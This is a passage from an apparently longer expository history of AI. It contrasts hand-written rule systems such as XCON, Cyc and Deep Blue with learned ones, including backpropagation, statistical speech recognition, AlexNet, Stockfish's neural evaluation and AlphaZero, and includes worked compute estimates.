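A faster computer can derive more of Cn(*K*), the statements that follow from the knowledge base *K*, but nothing outside it. With default rules, as in Cyc, further reasoning may also overturn an earlier conclusion, but the program still has only *K* to work from. This limit matters less in mathematics, where a few axioms imply a vast number of theorems, and in chess, where the rules determine which move is best. Extra search can therefore find valuable results in both. But nobody has a short list of axioms that implies how to configure a VAX or what happens to a melted statue.

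When no rule matched the current subtask, XCON treated the subtask as finished and moved on, so a missing rule did not stop the program. During XCON's first months of wider use, Digital's staff reported suspected problems with about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the parts database, errors in the order as entered, and false alarms. The first two groups were faults in the program's knowledge of configuration, which probably affected about 16% of orders.

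Even deriving what *K* implies took a lot of human work. Cyc's most general reasoning method was so slow that the system ran faster with it switched off, and its developers had to write more than 1,000 specialised reasoning modules to use instead.

### What written rules still do better

When XCON made a mistake, McDermott could find the rule responsible and ask an expert which of its conditions was wrong. He then changed the rule, or split it into two rules for situations that the program had failed to tell apart. After he corrected the 12 mistakes in the 1979 test, XCON configured all the affected orders properly. A trained network that misreads a 4 has no such rule to find, and training it further to correct that error can change its other answers. Changing a rule can affect other cases too, but a maintainer can read the rules and see which ones mention the same facts.

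Explicit knowledge also lets a program show its reasoning. Cyc could list the statements and steps behind an answer, so a user who doubted it could look for a false premise. Bobrow and colleagues add that the same knowledge can serve more than one purpose. Their example is a payroll program that could also tell an employee how two more deductions would change the tax bill. An ordinary payroll program would need new code to do this. Such advantages are part of the current case for combining rules with learned systems.

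People can even prove that some hand-written programs are correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for the main part of CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. A proof checker confirmed that the translated code behaves as the original specifies. They could prove this because they could define exactly what a correct translation is. There was no such definition for XCON's task, because a correct configuration was whatever Digital's experts accepted. McDermott warned the company that the program would always make occasional mistakes, as human experts do.

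## 1986 to 2012: how gradient training put large computers to use

Unlike Samuel's checkers program, a neural network can form its own features in the layers between its input and output, if its training method can calculate how each unit in those layers should change. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described an efficient way to do this, called backpropagation. David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants. The method could use far more computing power than anyone had in 1986, and most computer vision researchers did not accept it until 2012.

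### Features that nobody wrote

In a network like the digit reader, each middle unit passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a curve. These units are called "hidden" because the training examples give the correct output but not what the middle units should do. The perceptron, an older kind of network, also had a middle stage, but people set its connections by hand.

Rumelhart and colleagues tested their method on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The trees yield 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about anyone's nationality or generation. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also got the four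 remaining facts right, though four cases make a very small test.

### One step with two weights

The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input *x*, one hidden unit *h*, one output *y* and two weights. Leaving out the curve, *h* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x* and *y* = *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*. Suppose that *x* = 2, the correct output is 3, and the weights start at *w*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and *w*<sub>2</sub> = 2. The forward pass computes the output and the loss *E*:

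$$h = 0.5 \times 2 = 1, \qquad y = 2 \times 1 = 2, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-3)^2 = 0.5$$

The backward pass starts from the error at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to find how the loss responds to each earlier quantity:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y} = y - 3 = -1$$

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y} \times h = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial h} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y} \times w_2 = -2$$

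$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial h} \times x = -4$$

The last two slopes, −1 for *w*<sub>2</sub> and −4 for *w*<sub>1</sub>, make up the gradient. Both are negative, so raising either weight a little lowers the loss, and *w*<sub>1</sub> has four times as much effect. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 moves *w*<sub>1</sub> to 0.7 and *w*<sub>2</sub> to 2.05. The output becomes 2.87 and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.008. A step size of 0.2 would overshoot, giving an output of 5.72 and a loss of 3.7.

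The slope for *w*<sub>1</sub> reuses ∂*E*/∂*h*, the slope for the hidden unit. In a larger network, thousands of weights may feed into one hidden unit. Backpropagation takes little computation because the computer works out that unit's slope once and reuses it for all of those weights.

### What a gradient costs

A computer could also find the slopes by changing one parameter at a time. If it raised *w*<sub>1</sub> from 0.5 to 0.501 and ran the network again, the loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.496, which implies a slope of about −4. It would then have to do the same for *w*<sub>2</sub>. With *N* parameters, this method takes *N* + 1 forward passes and gives only approximate slopes.

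Backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many parameters (*N*) the network has. The forward pass takes about 2*N* operations for many kinds of layer, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. In the backward pass, each layer does two calculations of the same size as its forward one, one to find the slopes for its own weights and one to find the slopes for the outputs of the layer below. The backward pass therefore takes about 4*N* operations.

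For a network with a billion parameters, the two methods compare as follows:

$$\text{backpropagation: } 2 \times 10^9 + 4 \times 10^9 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ operations}$$

$$\text{testing each parameter: } (10^9 + 1) \times 2 \times 10^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

To work out a single small step, a machine that performs 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second would need 6 milliseconds with backpropagation and 23 days with the separate tests. Turing's random trials would also take much more computation than backpropagation, because with a billion parameters, a small step in a random direction (or its opposite, whichever lowers the loss) reduces the loss on average by about 1/40,000 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

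Epoch AI counted operations layer by layer and found that the backward pass usually takes close to twice as many as the forward pass, though the ratio ranges from one to three across networks. The first layer has no layer below it to correct, so its backward pass takes only as many operations as its forward pass. The small digit network has nearly all its weights in its first layer, so a training step takes closer to two times the operations of a forward pass than the usual estimate of three.

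Gradients can take little computation to find in programs other than neural networks, too. K. V. Kim, Yurii Nesterov and B. V. Cherkassky published a theorem about this in 1984, which Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues explain in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026). If a program computes a number from *n* inputs in *T* elementary operations, finding all *n* slopes takes at most *C* × *T* operations, where *C* does not depend on *n* or on how the program is arranged. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives *C* as less than 6 and typically 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 as common. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* calls a closely related theorem "one of the pillars of modern machine learning".

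Running a network and measuring its loss gives one number. Computing the gradient takes a few times as much computation and gives a number for every parameter. Each reward or punishment gave Turing's pupil at most one bit.

Backpropagation needs memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses. Gasnikov and colleagues call this memory use the bottleneck in training large networks. Programmers often have the computer discard some of these results and recalculate them when needed, which saves memory but takes more computation.

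These counts also give a rule for the cost of a whole training run. A language model learns by predicting each token of its training text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Every token requires a forward pass and a backward pass, so training *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about

$$(2N + 4N) \times D = 6ND$$

operations. A billion parameters and ten billion tokens come to 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. That is almost two years' work at 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, or about 17 hours at 10<sup>15</sup>. Later researchers measured how the loss falls as *N* and *D* grow.

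### Why the work suits parallel hardware

The units in one layer don't depend on each other, so a computer can calculate them all at once. It can also process many training examples in parallel with the same weights, then add up their gradients and update the weights once. The layers must still be calculated one after another. Rumelhart and colleagues noted in 1986 that their method could easily run on parallel hardware.

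Graphics processors, built to compute many pixels at once, are good at this kind of repetitive arithmetic. Processing examples in batches helps further because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, fetching a weight from memory is slow, and a batch lets the processor use each fetched weight for many examples.

XCON's work was much harder to divide, because each rule firing depended on the ones before it. Extra processors could have helped compare rules with facts, but they could not have carried out 1,056 dependent steps at the same time.

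### Why a rule base has no gradient

Suppose Digital had wanted to improve XCON automatically, using the number of wrong configurations among 50 test orders as the loss. A rule's conditions either hold or don't, so most small edits to a rule would leave all 50 results unchanged, and a few would change several at once. The slope of the loss is therefore zero almost everywhere, and no calculation can identify which of the 6,200 rules to change, or in which direction, for a small gain.

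Digital could have tried edits one at a time. At 2.5 minutes per order, testing a single edit to each rule on all 50 orders would have taken 775,000 minutes, or about a year and a half. Testing edits separately would have missed those that help only in combination, and experts would first have had to supply correct configurations for all 50 orders.

Programmers can partly solve the problem by giving rules numerical strengths and tuning those strengths with gradient descent. This makes the program partly a learned system, but tuning still cannot add a missing rule.

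The theorem that gradients take little computation has limits. Gasnikov and colleagues note that it doesn't apply when the number to improve comes from a physical measurement or from somebody else's software, because the computer then has no chain of elementary operations to follow backwards. Sharp corners in a function are less of a problem. Many modern networks use max(0, *x*), which has a corner at zero, and backpropagation still works in practice.

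### Statistics replace rules in speech and translation

In speech recognition, learning displaced written rules before neural networks were ready to compete. Most researchers in the 1970s tried to encode what linguists know about sounds and grammar, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, written by a company that sells speech recognition. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which he headed from 1972 to 1993, according to Johns Hopkins University, treated the task as a problem in probability. As KubeDojo's *The Statistical Underground* explains, the recognizer had to choose the string of words that best accounted for the recorded sound. If *A* is the sound and *W* a possible string of words, it looks for

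$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W) \, P(W)$$

The first factor is the probability that someone saying *W* would produce the sound *A*. IBM estimated it with hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of states, each roughly matching part of a speech sound. Every state has a probability of leading to each possible next state and a probability of producing each kind of sound. The states are called hidden because the computer receives only the sound. Training starts with rough probabilities, works out which states probably produced each moment of the recordings, adjusts the probabilities to match, and repeats. Each round makes the recordings at least as probable under the model as before.

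The second factor, *P*(*W*), is the probability of the words themselves. The group estimated it mainly by counting how often each word followed the one or two words before it in a large collection of text. Such a model would score "pen" in "the box is in the pen" by how often it follows "in the", without using any information about the size of boxes. Jelinek's favourite word for these models was "moronic", according to a comment on *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), but they improved with more text, without new rules.

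From the late 1980s, members of the IBM group used the same approach for translation. Their program learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Given a French sentence, it chose the English sentence most likely to be its source. In Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Fred Jelinek Dies at 77*, a colleague recalls that Jelinek's ideas first met some hostile reviews and later became mainstream. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) reports that two independent surveys of papers at the main conference on language processing found a striking shift towards learning from data. It describes this as the return of an older fashion, since researchers had also favoured statistics in the 1950s.

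People often sum up the period with Jelinek's supposed remark that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist. The wording is uncertain, and according to *very sad news* (2010), Jelinek basically denied in a 2009 speech that it had ever happened. The systems also still used linguistic knowledge, since people supplied pronunciations and decided how the model's states should connect.

### More text for simple learners

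By 2001 the web and other sources held hundreds of billions of words, but researchers still usually compared learning methods on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft, and before working on better algorithms or features, they tried giving existing methods much more text (*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, 2001).

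In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Almost any edited text uses the right word, so it supplied correct examples without hand labelling. They collected a billion words, about 1,000 times as many as anyone had used for this task, and trained four simple learners on larger and larger portions. They then tested the learners on a million words from the Wall Street Journal, which was left out of the training text. For all four, accuracy was still rising at a billion words, by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold. Equal gains therefore required ever larger amounts of text, and the learned models also took up more and more memory.

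Banko and Brill also tested whether the extra text needed correct labels. They trained ten versions of one learner on a million correctly labelled words, had them label more text, and added the cases on which all ten agreed to the training data.

| Training text | Accuracy on then/than | Accuracy on among/between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.24% | 81.83% |
| The same, plus 100 million words labelled by the program | 97.15% | 82.70% |
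| The same, plus 500 million words labelled by the program | 95.88% | 82.48% |
| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.78% | 90.21% |

Training on a thousand times as many correct examples removed about two-thirds of the errors on "then" and "than" and almost half of those on "among" and "between". Training on the program's own labels helped a little and then did harm, probably because those labels favoured easy cases. A learner can use extra computing power this way only if someone can supply suitable examples, and few tasks come with a billion ready-made ones.

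### ImageNet and AlexNet

Neural networks excited researchers in the 1980s but then disappointed them, because networks with many layers were very hard to train. They made their comeback in speech recognition. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2009 two graduate students used Nvidia graphics processors to train a network that slightly beat the best existing results on a standard test of recognizing speech sounds, and that by 2012 Google was using a similar network for voice search on Android phones.

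Computer vision was slower to change. Most researchers assumed that a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task. Around 2012 a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that its neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto tell this story in the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that changed researchers' minds by presenting the network now known as AlexNet.

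ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues assembled it from the web and hired people online to label it. The annual contest used 1,000 of the categories, with 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for testing. Programs could make five guesses per image, and their top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

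AlexNet had 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each unit depends on a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share the same weights. This builds in the knowledge that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. It also greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer has 290,400 units and the image consists of 150,528 numbers, so connecting every unit to every number would take about 44 billion weights. With 11-by-11 patches and shared weights, the layer needs about 35,000.

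Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics processors with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network went through the training images about 90 times. A forward pass takes about 1.4 billion operations per image, so the whole run took roughly

$$3 \times 1.4 \times 10^9 \times 90 \times 1.2 \times 10^6 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{17}$$

operations, more than half a million times as many as the small digit network needed. The 6*ND* rule, with images in place of tokens, would give only about a twelfth of this, because it assumes that each weight works once per example, and convolutional weights work at many positions.

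| Entry in the 2012 contest | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Best rival: several classifiers using hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Five similar networks, averaged | 16.4% |
| Seven networks, averaged | 15.3% |

AlexNet's famous 15.3% error rate slightly overstates its lead, since two of the seven networks behind it had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. But even a single network made almost a third fewer errors than the best rival, which averaged several classifiers. The rival's features were statistical summaries of small image patches, computed in ways people had designed, whereas AlexNet learned its features from the pixels.

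AlexNet's size helped make it more accurate. A version with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, trained on one graphics processor, had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points higher. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". By 2015 other teams had cut the error to about a third of AlexNet's, though they also used more layers and many new techniques. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave LeCun and others much of the credit for developing convolutional networks, and said Li's team had supplied the essential missing ingredient, a labelled collection large enough to show what such networks could do.

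### Would large networks get stuck, or just memorise?

Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it could stop in a shallow dip in the loss when a much deeper one lies elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues found that this happened very rarely, although many people had expected it to be a serious problem. It occurred only in networks with barely enough connections for their task, and adding a few connections opened new directions in which the loss could fall. A point traps gradient descent only if the loss rises in every direction around it, a condition that is hard to satisfy when there are millions of directions. This is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the lowest point.

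Deep networks had trouble learning largely because the training signal shrank as it passed back through the layers. The S-shaped curve in early networks has a slope of at most 1/4, and the backward pass multiplies the signal by this slope at every layer. After ten layers, the signal can shrink to about a millionth of its original size unless large weights make up for it. AlexNet used max(0, *x*), whose slope is 1 for any positive input. In a test on smaller images, a four-layer network with this function reached a given training error six times faster than one with an S-shaped curve. Krizhevsky and colleagues later concluded that, to shine, deep networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

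Memorisation was a more serious worry. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so the labels of all 1.2 million images contain about 12 million bits. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, ample room to store the labels, and without countermeasures it fit the training images much better than new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and varied their colours. They also used dropout, which switches off half the units in certain layers at random for each example, so that no unit can rely on particular other units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. Much as with the warped digits, the extra computation was used to make the network work on new images.

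The contest tested AlexNet on 150,000 new images, so memorising cannot explain its lead. Researchers still do not fully understand why very large networks predict new cases so well, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) lists this among the field's open questions.

### What universal approximation leaves out

People often explain the success of neural networks with the universal approximation theorem. It states that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. The theorem holds for nearly all the activation functions used in networks.

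The universal approximation theorem puts no useful limit on how large the network must be. A 28-by-28 image whose pixels are each black or white has 2<sup>784</sup>, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, possible versions. A network with one hidden unit for each version could give any set of answers, but so could a printed table of the same length, and nobody could build either. *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) notes that the size can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't cover training or generalisation. Gradient descent may never find a suitable network even if one exists, and a network that fits every training example may still fail on new ones.

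A deep network can need far fewer units than a shallow one to compute the same function. A layer with two max(0, *x*) units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that both ends map to 0 and the middle maps to 1. Repeating the fold 30 times takes 60 units and produces a zigzag with 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) straight pieces. In a network with only one hidden layer, each unit can add at most one bend, so the same zigzag needs about a billion units. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) cites a theorem by Matus Telgarsky that extends this idea to comparisons between deeper networks. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar gap for a function that changes only gently. Networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate this function well unless their width or their weights grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but networks with two hidden layers can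 do so without that growth.

Mathematicians built these functions to make the point, and photographs may not resemble them. But AlexNet also depended on its depth. Removing any of its middle layers raised its single-guess error by about 2 percentage points, although each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the parameters. Bengio and colleagues believe deep networks do well because each layer can combine the features below it in many ways to form more abstract ones. Researchers have since found such combinations inside trained networks.

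## 1997 to 2026: written and learned programs compared in chess, Go and weather forecasting

Chess is the best example of hand-written programs turning computing power into skill. While other researchers were training systems to recognize speech and photographs, chess programmers kept writing rules by hand, and their programs played better as computers got faster. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But in 2023 the developers of Stockfish, the leading chess program, deleted its hand-written rules for judging positions because a neural network judged them better.

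### A small game tree

A chess program looks ahead much as Samuel's checkers program did, assuming that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose it has three possible moves, and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
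| C | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees at least 3. The first reply to B scores 2. The opponent could play that reply, so B is worth at most 2, and the program can drop it without scoring the other two replies. It drops C after one reply for the same reason. This is the alpha-beta pruning that Samuel used, and here it finds the best move after scoring five positions instead of nine.

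The savings grow quickly with depth. If every position has *b* legal moves and the program looks *d* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, a full search scores *b<sup>d</sup>* positions. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning scores only

$$b^{\lceil d/2 \rceil} + b^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking eight moves ahead means examining about 2.3 trillion positions without pruning. Pruning can cut that to about 3 million, but only if the program tries the best moves first. If it had tried the moves in the order C, B, A, it would have scored all nine positions in the table. Chess programmers therefore wrote rules for guessing which moves were promising. *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) credits Mac Hack Six, a 1967 MIT program that beat most casual players, with better move ordering and a memory table for positions that came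 up more than once.

Even with perfect ordering, each extra move of depth multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35, so a computer twice as fast can look only about 0.4 of a move further ahead. Extra depth still made programs stronger. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle play each other, and the version that looked four moves ahead scored 16 out of 20 points against the one that looked three moves ahead.

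### Deep Blue

Deep Blue ran on 480 special-purpose chips and examined an average of 200 million positions a second. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. In the 30 seconds that Samuel's program needed for 4,000 positions, Deep Blue could examine 6 billion.

Deep Blue's designers also put a great deal of chess knowledge into it. They cared more about fitting the whole evaluation function onto the chip than about the chip's speed. They tried to include every consideration they could find in chess books, plus extra terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. An earlier machine by some of the same people, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Deep Blue was almost 300 times faster and had a far more detailed evaluation, and it won the 1997 match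 by only 3½ points to 2½. Because both speed and knowledge had increased, we can't tell from the match how much each contributed. Later tests isolated the effect of speed by changing nothing else.

### What a faster computer adds

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated *D* points above an opponent should on average score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 250 gives 81%.

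Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a hand-written evaluation. Copies of the program played each other, one with half as much time as the other, and Hippke kept halving the time until the slowest copy examined about 4,300 positions per move. The first doubling from that level gained 335 rating points. The last one, which took the program from 8.7 to 17.5 million positions per move, gained 14. Grouping the doublings in threes smooths out some of the noise:

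| Positions examined per move | Rating gain from 8 times the compute |
|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 813 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 314 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 210 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 62 |

The gains are large at first and shrink steadily, by an amount that depends on the program and the test. In a similar experiment with the program Houdini 3, gains fell from about 303 points per doubling to 79. *Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish team's own measurements, reports that eight times as much thinking time added 218 points, or about 73 per doubling, in games that started with a minute per side. Draws explain some of the shrinkage, since two very strong players draw most of their games whatever their difference in speed.

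People also kept improving the software. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a 1997 home computer. Contemporary programs did not reach that level on home computers until around 2006. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those years, processors at a similar price became about eight times faster. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the compute closed 30–50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list used, so Hippke attributes that share of the progress to hardware and the other 50–70% to software.

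The division is rough. Hippke played only fast games, with half a minute per game or less. Hardware's share is 60% when measured in doublings of compute instead of rating points, because it supplied three of the five doublings that the old program needed. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) describes a problem with any comparison of this kind. Programmers design each program for the computers of its day, so a test at modern strength counts adaptation to faster machines as general improvement. Stockfish 13 already had a learned evaluation function, so some of the software progress that Hippke measured came from learning.

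### Why search was not enough for Go

Search depends on exact rules, which let a program work out every position that can follow from the current one. It also needs a fast way to generate those positions, because it will examine millions of them. Chess provides both, and counting the pieces gives a crude but useful evaluation of each position, whereas configuring computers at Digital offered nothing comparable.

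The Chinese board game Go has simple, exact rules, but for decades its programs were weak. The number of legal moves, about 250 in a typical position, only partly explains this. In three minutes at Deep Blue's speed, a program with ideal pruning could look about 13 moves ahead in chess and between eight and nine in Go. Samuel's program played reasonable checkers with a shallower search than either.

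The bigger difficulty was the evaluation function. All stones in Go are alike, so there is no equivalent of counting a queen as nine pawns, and a group of stones that looks secure may prove lost dozens of moves later. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, reports that no scientist found successful written rules for judging Go positions. From 2006, programmers partly avoided this problem by having the computer play many quick, mostly random games from a position and count how often each side won. Those programs reached the level of strong amateurs, well below professionals.

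### Stockfish replaces its evaluation function

The chess engine Stockfish provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison of written and learned knowledge. Its developers kept the search and replaced the hand-written evaluation function with a learned one.

The old evaluation, like Samuel's, was a weighted sum of features. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the features, which included the pieces' value and mobility, pawn structure and king safety. People designed the features and set their weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, so even this program had learned a little. The developers also wrote many rules for the search. One of them tests what would happen if the program skipped its turn. If the position would still be very good, it probably needs no closer look.

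In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a neural network that scores positions using little more than the locations of the pieces. The same alpha-beta search then uses those scores. In 60,000 fast games with equal time for both sides, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version without it, a gain of about 93 rating points. With twice the time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points.

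The network won although it typically halves the number of positions Stockfish examines per second, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the program's documentation. It would be slower still without a hand-written shortcut. A move changes only a few squares, so the program updates the affected part of the network's calculation and reuses the rest. When the developers switched this shortcut off in a 2023 test, the speed fell by 46% and the program lost about 68 rating points.

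In the tournaments recorded in *Useful data*, Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, gained 174 to 217 rating points over Stockfish 11, depending on the openings used. Stockfish 11 had gained only 24 to 32 over its predecessor. Some of the larger gain may come from other changes in Stockfish 12.

By August 2023 Stockfish's developers estimated that the old evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the new one, and they removed it. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note accompanying the change, calls the old evaluation "probably the best of its class". It made up roughly a quarter of the program's code, but removing it weakened the program by only about 2 points. By then Stockfish used it only when one side was so far ahead in pieces that a quick, inaccurate score was enough.

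The first networks learned from the program they were improving, so the comparison doesn't fully separate learning from human knowledge. The developers had the engine search millions of positions to a moderate depth and trained the network to predict the resulting scores. The network therefore learned to estimate in one step the score the engine would reach by searching several moves ahead with its hand-written evaluation. Samuel's program had corrected its scores in a similar way, but a network, unlike a weighted sum, can also represent how features combine.

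Stockfish has since switched to training on positions scored by Leela, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, trained on more than 100 billion of these positions, and Stockfish 19, released later that year, trained on several times as many.

People still add chess knowledge to Stockfish. Version 18 gave the network extra inputs that record which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. People also keep improving the hand-written search. Stockfish 10 examined 135 million positions to reach a nominal depth of 30 moves from the opening position, while Stockfish 17 examined 6.3 million. The depths are not strictly comparable, because newer versions skip more moves, and better evaluation improves the choice of which moves to skip. The strongest chess program of 2026 combines a learned evaluation with a search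 that people wrote and still refine.

### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

In Go, programs learned what programmers had failed to write by hand. DeepMind, a London company, trained AlphaGo's networks first on records of human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from its own games. AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

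AlphaZero has one network with two outputs. Given a position, it produces a probability for each legal move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The parameters start out random, so at first both are worthless. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The program explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. It follows one line of play at a time, favouring moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
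2. It records how often the search chose each move from the current position. These proportions, **π**, are usually a better guide than the network's first guess.
3. It picks a move according to **π**, does the same for the other side, and continues to the end of the game. The rules give the result, *z*.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters, θ, to lower the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

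The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's choices, and the third discourages very large weights. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but the search looks further ahead and 60% of its visits go to that move. Training pushes the 20% towards 60%, so the next search starts with better probabilities and can look further along the promising lines. The program uses computation to produce its own training examples, without any human games.

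Training AlphaZero took a lot of computation. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Training for chess lasted nine hours and covered about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. A single one of the 5,000 chips would have needed more than five years to generate the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 in chess after four hours of training, and in Go it took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

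AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It scored 57% of the points, equivalent to a rating lead of about 50. Critics had complained that the conditions of an earlier match, played at one minute a move, were unfair to Stockfish. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, a Chess.com report, the longer games resolved that objection.

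AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. It fell behind only when its time was cut to a thirtieth. Its evaluation was good enough to make most of the search unnecessary. But scoring one position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than adding up hand-written features, so AlphaZero didn't necessarily use less computation. The comparison can't be exact, because AlphaZero's network ran on four specialised chips and Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores.

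AlphaZero's style of play showed the quality of its evaluation. It often gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says in Silver, Hubert and colleagues' *AlphaZero* (2018) that traditional engines make few obvious mistakes but can drift in positions with no solution they can calculate. A program depends most on its evaluation in these positions.

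A trained Go network needs little search to play well. A reader commenting on Christiano's proposal reports that KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core when it looks at just one continuation per move. The reader adds that the older programs cannot reach that level even on large computing clusters.

AlphaZero's method is flexible in a limited sense. The same algorithm and network design learned chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes, whereas a hand-written chess program would need a new evaluation function for shogi. But each game required its own network, trained from scratch, so the chess network cannot play Go. People also supplied the rules, which the method uses to generate positions and determine who has won.

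### Training and search as substitutes

AlphaZero can use extra computation for training before a game or for search during it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far one can replace the other in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The board can be any size, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, which gave Jones a fixed standard for comparison.

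Jones trained about 200 networks, from a single layer with one unit to eight layers of 1,024 units each, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play one another. Between random and perfect play, the best networks gained about 500 rating points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and this rate was the same on every board size. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

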